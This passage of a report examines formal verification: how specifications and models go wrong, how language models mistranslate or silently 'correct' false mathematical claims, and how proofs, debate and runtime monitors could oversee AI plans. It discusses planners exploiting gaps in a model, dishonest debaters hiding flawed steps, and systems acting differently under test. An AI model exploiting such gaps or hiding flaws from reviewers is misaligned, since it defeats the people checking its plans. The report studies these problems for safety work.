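Suppose someone adds the assumption that x and y are always positive, meaning only to rule out negative coordinates. Zero is not positive, so the starting point breaks the assumption and the model has no initial states. The invariant "0 = 1" then passes every check, even though no state satisfies it. Every initial state satisfies it because there are none, and no step leads out of it because no step starts in it. It also implies every safety property, including "y is never 6", which the real robot violates with its first move north.

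*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) reports a language model making this kind of mistake. Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, was given the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) In its translation, Kimina made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is impossible and the false claim can be proved. When the claim had the correct answer, Kimina correctly made x a real number.

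The property can also be too weak. Suppose the robot starts at (0, 4) and someone writes the safety property as x² + y² > 3, forgetting to square the radius. The condition x + y ≥ 4 is inductive and implies x² + y² ≥ 8, so the proof succeeds. But two moves south-east take the robot to (2, 2), inside the danger zone.

A weak property is harder to spot when the wording is nearly right. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that, under certain conditions, a function reaches a maximum, meaning that some point has a value at least as high as every other point's. Swapping two phrases gives "for every point, some point has a value at least as high", which is trivially true because each point's value is at least as high as itself. Lean accepts both statements, and both have proofs.

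Finally, the model can leave out a step. Suppose the robot starts at (0, 5) again, but the wind sometimes blows it one point south. Two gusts take it to (0, 3), which is dangerous because it is exactly 3 from the origin. If the model leaves out the wind, the proof that the robot never reaches a dangerous point is still valid for that model.

### Whether the model describes the system

A formal model that a language model writes from a program is an interpretation of that program. Tolmach and Klaus note that the formal model may omit an error path, or assume that one piece of code never interrupts another, and that the proofs will succeed anyway.

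*SysMoBench* (2025) tests how well language models write TLA+ models of real systems from their code, starting with a simple lock from an operating system. According to Tolmach and Klaus, the leading language models scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code.

When the researchers asked Claude to model the version of Raft in Etcd, a widely used data store, it produced more or less the specification printed in the appendix of the original Raft paper. This passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Another generated model was of ZooKeeper, where servers vote for a leader. The real code keeps only each server's latest vote, but the model kept every vote in a set. If a server votes for B and then for C, the real system counts only the vote for C, while the model still has both. Newer language models may do better, but a syntax score wouldn't show whether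 they do.

A more reliable way to get a model is to translate the code mechanically, with a fixed rule for each construct in the programming language. Tolmach and Klaus prefer this partly because correcting a bad rule corrects every translation that used it, whereas correcting a language model's output fixes only that output. Their company does this kind of work, so they have an interest in the argument, but it seems right. A test that takes less work is *differential fuzzing*, which runs the model and the real program on the same generated inputs and compares the results. It catches some errors but doesn't prove that the two agree.

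Neither method works as it stands when the model is deliberately simpler than the system, such as a protocol model in which messages have no size. Someone then has to show that the model includes every relevant behaviour of the real system. IronFleet's developers proved this for their Paxos library. Tolmach and Klaus say that automatic formalisation tends to skip this step.

### Whether the property says what people want

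Some requirements never become formal properties. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, points out that nobody can prove an app recognises birds without first formalising what a bird is. Other requirements are precise but don't fit the usual form. "A phone uses no more energy in energy-saving mode than in normal mode" compares two runs, as does the rule against leaking information. "The player can win this game" requires only one winning run, whereas an invariant must hold in every run. Some of these have workarounds, but a reviewer should ask which requirements are missing from the property.

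Even a formally written property can be wrong in several ways. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates four of them with a program that searches a sorted list for the number k. The program should return the first position where k occurs, counting from 0, or −1 if k is absent.

| Faulty specification | Case that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Every number in the list must be larger than the one before | 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 is a valid list |
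| The list only has to have the stated length | 3, 2, 3 is not sorted |
| The answer must be a position where k occurs | If k is 24 in the first list, the answer is −1 |
| Any position where k occurs will do | If k is 20 in the first list, 3 is wrong and 1 is right |

Some of these faults are more dangerous than others. The second and third make it impossible to prove a correct program correct, so somebody will probably notice them. The first allows a proof that doesn't cover lists with repeated numbers, and the last allows a proof of a program that returns wrong answers.

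Agarwal and colleagues gave language models 581 tasks of this kind, based on programming-contest problems and much harder than the example. The models had to write specifications for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% right. Other leading models got between 51.1% and 57.8%, and open models got between 21.5% and 25.5%. The models often failed on problems for which they could write a correct program.

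Translation is least reliable when there is an error to find. Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 reasoning steps from mathematical solutions that experts had marked as correct, and had a language model make each step false with a small change. They then gave both versions to eight translation systems and tried to prove or refute the results. If a false step became a provable statement, the system had made a *silent correction*. All four systems trained specifically for translation did this often, and Goedel, which handled correct steps best, generally did it most. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training these systems to produce provable statements led them to repair mistakes. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7, did it much less.

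Real mistakes show the same pattern. In *LeanSide* (2026), a system translated students' proofs into Lean one step at a time, and experts judged whether each translation was faithful. They found 18 unfaithful translations among 1,038 correct steps, but 22 among 117 incorrect ones. The most common cause was a small slip by the student, such as multiplying matrices of the wrong shape, which the system corrected although it was instructed to preserve the student's meaning.

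Feedback from a checker can make this worse. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) describes an agent that translates theorems into Lean and uses the compiler's error messages to repair its attempts. Of 227 translations, 198 compiled, but only 131 met the study's standard for stating the intended theorem. Human reviewers looked at the 67 that compiled but didn't meet the standard, and agreed about 54 of them.

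Published reference translations can also be wrong. *Ground False* audited 367 Lean statements from ProofNet, a collection that researchers use to test other systems. It found that 104 were false, which at least means they can't be proved, and another 100 were not false but differed in meaning from the originals.

### Guessing the rule the programmer had in mind

Most software has no written specification, so a language model would have to work out the intended rules from the code. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) indirectly tested whether models can do this. A logic bug violates a rule the program was supposed to follow. The study calls such rules invariants, but in this report's terms they are closer to the safety property than to the stronger condition that proves it.

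*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the experiment, in which researchers took 21 known bugs from four programs, including the database SQLite, and gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each fix. In some trials the model had to infer the rule that the bug broke, and in others the researchers supplied the rule. A bug counted as found if the model produced an input on which the fixed and unfixed programs behaved differently.

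When the model had to infer the rule, it found 11 bugs by reviewing the code and 8 by attempting an informal proof that the code was correct. When it was given the rule, it found 20 and 21, respectively. Two other automated methods did badly with or without the rule. Fuzzing found one bug even with the rule, and symbolic execution, which explores a program with unknown values in place of inputs, confirmed two.

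So knowing the rule made a large difference, though the comparison probably exaggerates it, because a rule that a known bug breaks also hints at where to look. The researchers also never graded the rules that the model inferred, and assumed that a successful input came from correct reasoning about the rule. The gap is shrinking, since Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the 21 by code review without being told the rules. In the other six, the model had the complete source code and still missed what the code was supposed to do.

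### When people check the steps themselves

If a person rather than a program checks the steps, she has to understand the invariant to tell whether a step makes it false. The few experiments on this are discouraging.

Staats, Hong and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding User Understanding*, asked 30 students to judge invariants that a tool called Daikon had generated for three small Java classes. Daikon watches a program's test runs and reports conditions that were true every time, so some of them are false in general. The students first studied the code for 20 to 25 minutes and wrote five invariants of their own. They then marked between 84 and 127 generated ones as correct or incorrect, working on paper. The table shows how often they were wrong on average:

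| Java class | Graduates, correct invariants | Graduates, incorrect invariants | Undergraduates, correct invariants | Undergraduates, incorrect invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | 9.1% | 44.5% | 25.5% | 58.6% |
| Matrix | 24.1% | 26.1% | 31.0% | 39.9% |
| Polynomial | 28.6% | 53.9% | 31.7% | 45.3% |

Most of the generated invariants were correct. If we combine these averages, a student in five of the six groups would have had a better overall score by marking every invariant as correct, though she would have caught no errors.

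Staats and colleagues expected the larger classes to be harder, but the stack, with only 35 statements, produced the worst result in the table. Neither grades nor programming experience explained which students did well. The students were hurried, with less than 45 seconds per invariant, and only three to seven of them judged each class at each university. On the other hand, they didn't have to consider what the program was meant to do, because they could assume it was right and judge only what it actually did.

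An earlier study by Jeremy Nimmer and Michael Ernst found that people usually removed Daikon's incorrect invariants easily. The participants had a program that checked the invariants for them.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can judge a specification for a robot. They showed 62 adults a game of capture the flag on a grid and formal rules for the blue team's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, some plan could follow them and still lose, or no plan could follow them.

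Each person judged 30 cases and got 45% right on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. People leaned towards that answer. They were usually right about valid specifications, but wrong more often than right when the rules allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped. If so, they replayed a single imagined run instead of checking every run the rules allow.

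Participants were about equally accurate whether the specifications appeared as formulas, indented English or decision trees, although they preferred the English. The 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers claiming that people can easily interpret such specifications, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

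Most participants were new to this kind of task, and a wrong answer cost them well under a dollar. Siu and colleagues don't claim that an engineer checking a familiar machine would do as badly. But the rules in the study were short and simple compared with those for a real robot.

### Trying the property on examples

Writing a property down and trying it on examples exposes many of the errors described above, which makes much of this easier to judge than it sounds. If we test x² + y² > 3 on the point (2, 2), the point counts as safe, and anyone with a map of the danger zone can see the problem. If we run a solver to look for an initial state and it finds that none exists, we have found the impossible assumption. Each faulty specification of the list search fails on a single small case.

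Language models can do some of this work. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that infers properties of Python programs and tests those properties on generated inputs. The agent reads function names, comments and documentation for clues about what the code should do. A failed test means either the program or the property is wrong, and someone has to decide which.

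People also seem to judge single cases better than general rules. Siu and colleagues reanalysed a study in which students and researchers trained in a similar logic decided whether a given run obeyed a specification. They did better than the participants in Siu and colleagues' own study, but they were also trained and had two possible answers instead of three, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, one group of students did no better than chance on runs that broke the specification.

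The examples have to be good. Agarwal and colleagues found that fewer specifications passed as the tests became more numerous and varied. Some of their best tests were "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break rivals' programs that had already passed the official tests. The hacks exposed faulty specifications that the official tests had missed. Most projects don't have thousands of motivated rivals looking for edge cases, and someone who has misunderstood the requirement will probably choose examples that fit the misunderstanding.

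Asking another language model to review the specification isn't a full substitute, since in the same study it missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught. Comparing the specification with a trusted one works better, but anyone who already has a trusted specification has little need for a new one. In *VerusEval* (2026), fewer than half of the specifications that Verus had accepted could be proved equivalent to a reference version, though a specification without such a proof may still be correct. Tests on inputs and outputs rarely found a problem that this comparison had missed.

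Examples help least when the model leaves out a step. We could test the robot's safety property on every point of the grid and find nothing wrong, because the property is right and the mistake is that the model omits the wind. Comparing the model with recordings of the real robot might reveal the wind, but only if it was blowing during a recording.

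## Giving reviewers of an AI's plan the invariant

Approving an AI system's plan is harder than checking a program. The plan may involve disks, employees and customers as well as code, and the reviewer may see only a small part of it. Several proposals for using powerful AI systems safely depend on reviewers in this position.

### Planners, critics and executors

In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler argues against giving a large task to one AI system that makes its own plan and carries it out. In an *open agency*, some systems propose plans, others compare and criticise them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small actions with fixed budgets and schedules. These are roles, and the same capable model could fill all of them. The planner doesn't act, so it has to write its plan in a form other systems can follow. Drexler adds that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.

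davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, gives a more formal version. (davidad is the online name of David Dalrymple.) He separates modelling the world and finding out what people want from planning, and both of these from acting in real time. A program has to prove that a plan meets formal requirements in the model before the people affected decide whether to use it. He later replaced this draft with the plan for Safeguarded AI, a programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

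Reviewers in such a system may see one step at a time for several reasons. *Role Architectures*, which develops Drexler's idea, recommends giving each AI system short tasks with set inputs and a set range of actions. A system that approves deletions might therefore see one deletion and little else. The plan may also change while others are carrying it out, so nobody can approve the final version in advance. Finally, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an explanation people can judge may be too long for an AI system to write out, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

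Approving one step is useful only if it guarantees what the next reviewer will assume, so the reviewers need an inductive invariant.

### Reorganising the backups

Suppose a company asks an AI system to move its backups to new disks and delete spare copies to free space. Customers keep changing their records during the move. The safety property is that every record always has an intact copy, meaning one that is readable and matches the record's latest version. A catalogue lists the copies the company relies on.

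An obvious rule, "delete a copy only if another is listed", can lose a customer's change. Suppose copies A and B are listed, and the change reaches A while B is offline. B is now stale, so deleting A obeys the rule but destroys the only up-to-date copy. The system can reach this state, so no stronger invariant will help, and the company has to change its rules.

A better set of rules preserves the invariant that every record has at least one listed copy and that every listed copy is intact. This invariant implies the safety property.

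| Step | Rule | Why the invariant still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Make a copy | Use free space, and leave the new copy unlisted | No listed copy changes |
| List a copy | First verify that it matches the latest version | The newly listed copy is intact |
| Delete a listed copy | At least two copies must be listed | At least one remains, and it is intact |
| Change a record | Update at least one listed copy, and unlist every copy the change doesn't reach | Every copy still listed has the new version |

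Suppose A and B are listed, and the system copies the record to C, verifies the copy and lists it. A change then reaches A and C but not B, so B comes off the list. The system may now delete A, but after that it may not delete C, because C is the only listed copy left. Under the first rule, B would have stayed on the list, and the system could have deleted both A and C.

Someone reviewing a deletion needs to know only how many copies of the record are listed. The planner can reorder the steps or replace the plan halfway through without affecting earlier approvals, as long as it uses only these kinds of step.

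The action in each row has to happen as a single step. If a customer changes the record after the system has verified a copy but before the system lists that copy, a stale copy goes on the list. Two executors might also each see that two copies are listed, and each delete a different one. An open agency that gives work to several executors would need a lock to prevent this.

The invariant also has to be true at the start. A real company's catalogue probably lists some stale copies already, so the plan has to begin by verifying every listed copy. Otherwise, the company can lose a record even if every step passes its check.

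### Damage that nobody sees

Disks occasionally alter stored data without reporting an error, and the table has no step for this. When it happens to a listed copy, the catalogue stays the same but the invariant becomes false. If no other copy is intact, the record is lost, even though the reviewers applied every rule correctly.

We can add silent corruption to the model, but if it can damage any copy at any time, it can damage all of them, and no rules can make the safety property hold. So we have to assume a limit. Suppose the system regularly inspects every listed copy and repairs any damaged one from an intact one, and at most one copy of each record is damaged between inspections. The company could then keep at least two copies of each record listed by requiring three before a deletion and making every change reach at least two.

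The new invariant is that at least two copies are listed, at most one of them is damaged, and none is damaged if no corruption has occurred since the last inspection. The last clause needs a history variable because the system can't detect corruption when it happens. This invariant passes the step checks, but the proof now depends on the assumed limit. Two disks from the same faulty batch might fail in the same week, and the step checks can't reveal this risk because the limit is part of the model.

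### Who should supply the invariant?

The planner could supply the invariant. George Necula's *proof-carrying code*, introduced in 1997, works this way for programs from untrusted sources. The recipient publishes a safety policy, and the source sends a program with its loop invariants and a proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient's computer works out what needs proof from the program itself, then checks the proof. The recipient has to trust the checker, the policy and the description of what each machine instruction does, but not the source.

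Dalrymple describes a similar goal in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview about his programme. He wants AI systems to write code with a proof that a small trusted program can check, and notes that this is harder to cheat than a set of tests because the proof must cover every case.

Reviewers of a plan also have to make sure that the planner doesn't write the model or the safety property. A planner that wrote them could leave out silent corruption and still supply a valid proof. The executors also have to follow the plan that the proof is about. Ammann says in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 statement of the programme's aims, that anyone who relies on another party's proof needs a good reason to believe it concerns the system in question.

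An independent search tool, such as IC3 alone or combined with a language model, could also supply the invariant, even if the planner supplies nothing. For the first deletion rule, the tool would return the sequence of steps that destroys the last intact copy. Reviewers still have to trust the checker, the model and the property. They don't have to trust the tool, so its independence adds little once a checker has confirmed the invariant. The tool may also run out of time, leaving reviewers unsure whether the plan is unsafe or just hard to prove safe.

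The third option is for people to choose the invariant before anyone makes a plan. Reviewers can then study one condition carefully and test it on many examples, and a planner can't choose a condition that suits its own plan. But reviewers have to trust that the people who wrote the invariant thought of every kind of step. A fixed invariant also rules out some safe plans. For example, under the backup rules, the system can't move a record if there is no space for a second copy, even if it could move the record safely in small pieces.

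If a trusted program checks all three conditions of the induction rule, it matters little who supplies the invariant. It matters much more when people check the steps by eye, because a planner could offer a plausible condition with a gap they won't notice. It makes sense for people to write the model, the safety property and a few rules that apply to every plan, and for the planner to add any clauses its own plan needs. A program can then check everything.

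### The case for proofs about actions in the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want to extend such proofs to AI systems that act in the wider world. They ask for a *world model* that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that shows the system meets the specification in that model. The world model supplies the initial states and the step relation, and the specification supplies the safety property. An inductive invariant is one kind of evidence the verifier could accept. When certainty is not achievable, the verifier might instead prove an upper limit on the probability of harm.

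They mainly argue that testing isn't enough. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests are also weak evidence about new situations, including those that AI systems create, and about a system that behaves differently when it detects a test. As a precedent for relying on theory, they report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better understanding of engineering later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The bridge example shows the value of theory more than of proof, since bridge engineers also rely on safety margins and inspections.

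Dalrymple and colleagues also hope that written specifications will make AI systems easier to govern. Regulators and the public could dispute a specification before anyone uses the system, and rival parties could check the same proof without trusting each other.

ARIA has backed Safeguarded AI with £59 million. The programme originally aimed to show that AI systems could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and build agreement that powerful systems should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In November 2025 ARIA announced that it had dropped an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI systems, because Dalrymple expected general ones to acquire the same abilities soon. ARIA also cancelled a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems and made cybersecurity the programme's priority, according to its web page, *Safeguarded AI*.

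By May 2026 Nora Ammann had taken over as director. Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would end in late 2027. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA is currently inviting teams to write security software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles. A separate team will try to break the results.

ARIA attributes these changes to fast AI progress and to politics, so they don't show that proofs about physical systems have failed. But the programme's first demonstrations will now be in software, where an accurate model is easiest to write. Ammann cites a good precedent for this, the American project HACMS, in which verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

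### Can anyone model the world well enough?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to symbols and that we can't describe the physical world accurately enough in symbols. Formal verification of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars ruled out certain faults in the code but proved nothing about the landing itself. The essay cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in a Mars mission.

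Biology is even harder. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The essay argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a human body, with about 36 trillion cells, for years. Even with a good enough simulation, nobody could collect the data to start it. A project at Google that mapped one-millionth of a human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

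A commenter replied that Dalrymple and colleagues propose much narrower guarantees, such as that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens. That seems feasible, because the machine only has to recognise particular sequences. But their paper also proposes an AI system that verifies whether the risk from any given sequence is below a limit, and the objection applies fully to that.

However, a model doesn't always have to make predictions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to cover all of them. The backup model does this when it lets customers change any record at any time. But if a model allows too much, every plan counts as unsafe, as happened with unlimited corruption.

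Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest including the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, an n-step plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. An inductive invariant covers runs of any length, but with a fixed chance of model error at each step, confidence in the result still falls as the run gets longer.

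They also reply that any AI system that can carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to model the world well, so good models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a planner only has to predict what happens along its chosen route, while a proof has to cover everything that could happen. The planner's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can inspect.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a popular software-testing tool says that even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather ask directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model makes them explicit. For the backups, both approaches start by asking what could damage a copy. Anyone who asks this will probably think of silent corruption, and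 to write the model they then have to decide how much corruption the plan must survive.

A planner may also look for gaps in the model. A commenter on davidad's post warned that any system capable of finding a plan that satisfies the theorem also puts "adversarial pressure" on it. The backup rules have such a gap. To free space, the planner could replace every record with a blank one and update all the copies. Every listed copy would match the latest version, so the invariant would hold even though all the data was gone. To close this gap, the rules have to restrict who may change a record.

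### Harms, long specifications and imagined states

The backup property is easy to state, but it leaves out some harms. It would allow the system to put copies on a public server. It would also stop the company from erasing a record that a customer has a legal right to have erased.

Other harms are much harder to define. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. We could use a simpler measure that usually correlates with harm, but a capable system might score well on it and still cause harm.

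They suggest using stricter conditions that are enough for safety but easier to define, and stating requirements for the system as a whole. A specification can require that a car not hit anyone without defining what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. davidad likewise aims only to limit some of the worst outcomes and guarantee some basic goods, and compares his requirements to laws. These answers work well for collisions and lost records but not for misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead out of context.

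Another objection, which davidad raises against his own proposal, is that people judge formal statements poorly even when they are only a few hundred lines long. He hopes that the right concepts will make specifications much shorter, and points out that each line of Google's enormous codebase has had at least three reviewers. But Google's reviewers can also rely on tests and on experience with the running software, neither of which exists for an untried plan. He thinks AI systems could help people read specifications, but warns that an AI system's summary can be untrue and doesn't replace understanding the specification itself.

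Dalrymple and colleagues reply that nobody has to read the proof, since a program of a few hundred lines can check it. But people still have to read the model and the property. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on those two as proofs grow, and her programme is funding tools to help people examine both.

The experiments with Java invariants and capture the flag suggest that people are also poor judges of states they have to imagine. A program can help by showing them specific cases. davidad proposes AI services that look for sequences of events that the model allows but people would find surprising, or that meet the stated requirements but people would dislike. For the backups, a service might show a reviewer a state where every record is blank, or one where all the listed copies are in the same building. The second might make her think of a fire, which isn't in the model. This works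 only if the search happens to find a revealing case.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Without a formal proof, reviewers may have to rely on a long argument in ordinary language. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about a claim and narrow their disagreement until it is a single small point that a person can judge. Debate was meant to let people trust arguments far too long for them to read.

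In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested the idea with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a few flawed steps that neither side could locate. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can only say that each step has a small chance of being flawed, which a dishonest debater can also say about a correct argument.

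A very large number that nobody can factor in practice illustrates the problem. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't find its factors. A dishonest debater picks a value X and claims that the number has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but would have to factor the number to say which.

Reviewers who check only a sample of steps will probably miss a rare flaw. If a planner argues that 1,000 actions are each safe for a different reason, and one of those reasons is wrong, a reviewer who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it. The backup plan has only a few kinds of step, so reviewers can check them all, even if the plan has a million actions. But a planner could still hide a flaw in a long explanation of why one kind of step preserves the invariant, unless a program checks that explanation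 too.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that nobody has to find the flaw. A *prover* divides its claim into smaller ones, and an *estimator* gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and scores only if it is right.

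Suppose the main claim is true only if ten smaller claims are all true, exactly one of them is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each smaller claim a 90% chance of being true and still reject the main claim, because one of the ten must be false. If the prover can't tell which one is false, it gains nothing on average by challenging any of these estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can resist a dishonest prover in this way with an amount of computing comparable to the prover's.

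An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is *stable*, which means that small errors in the smaller claims have little effect on the conclusion. More precisely, if each answer has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a chance ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support the drug survives serious flaws in some of them. Here ρ is 4. (The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the earlier definition of stability, which had affected the main theorem.)

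Step-by-step proofs are much less stable, because one false step can make the whole proof fail. Suppose a debate repeatedly halves an argument that needs all of its 1,024 steps. Each division has ρ = 2, and reaching a single step takes ten divisions. The theorem then guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/2¹¹, or 1/2,048. The computing needed to detect a reward grows with the square of the reward's inverse, which here is about four million, so checking all 1,024 steps would take less computing.

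In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change people's views about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods of this kind. The new rules are better suited to claims that rest on many separate pieces of evidence. One such claim might be that at most one copy of a record goes bad between inspections, which people would have to judge from the failure records of many disks.

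### Checking each action as it happens

Even when nobody can prove a plan safe in advance, software can check each action just before an AI agent takes it. In the backup example, the software would count the copies listed in the catalogue and block the deletion of the last one. Such a checker is a security automaton, as Schneider defined it, and the catalogue is its record of the past.

ToolGate and the monitor in *SafetyDrift*, both from 2026, already work this way. The *SafetyDrift* monitor caught nearly all the violations in its test, but the test used recorded runs of simulated tasks, so it doesn't show how well the monitor would stop a planner that was looking for gaps in the monitor's rules.

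The checker has to review any action that nobody can undo, such as deleting the last intact copy, before the system takes it. The system also needs something safe to do after a refusal. The backup system can wait, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. They recommend a trustworthy backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state. The checker then has to refuse any action that would leave the backup controller unable to do so, even if the action causes no immediate harm.

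Monitoring can also test the model. Ammann's programme includes tools that compare actual events with what the model allows. If an inspection of the backups finds two damaged copies of the same record, more than one copy has gone bad since the last inspection, and the proof no longer applies. The company can stop deleting copies until it finds the cause, though by then some other record may already have lost its last intact copy.
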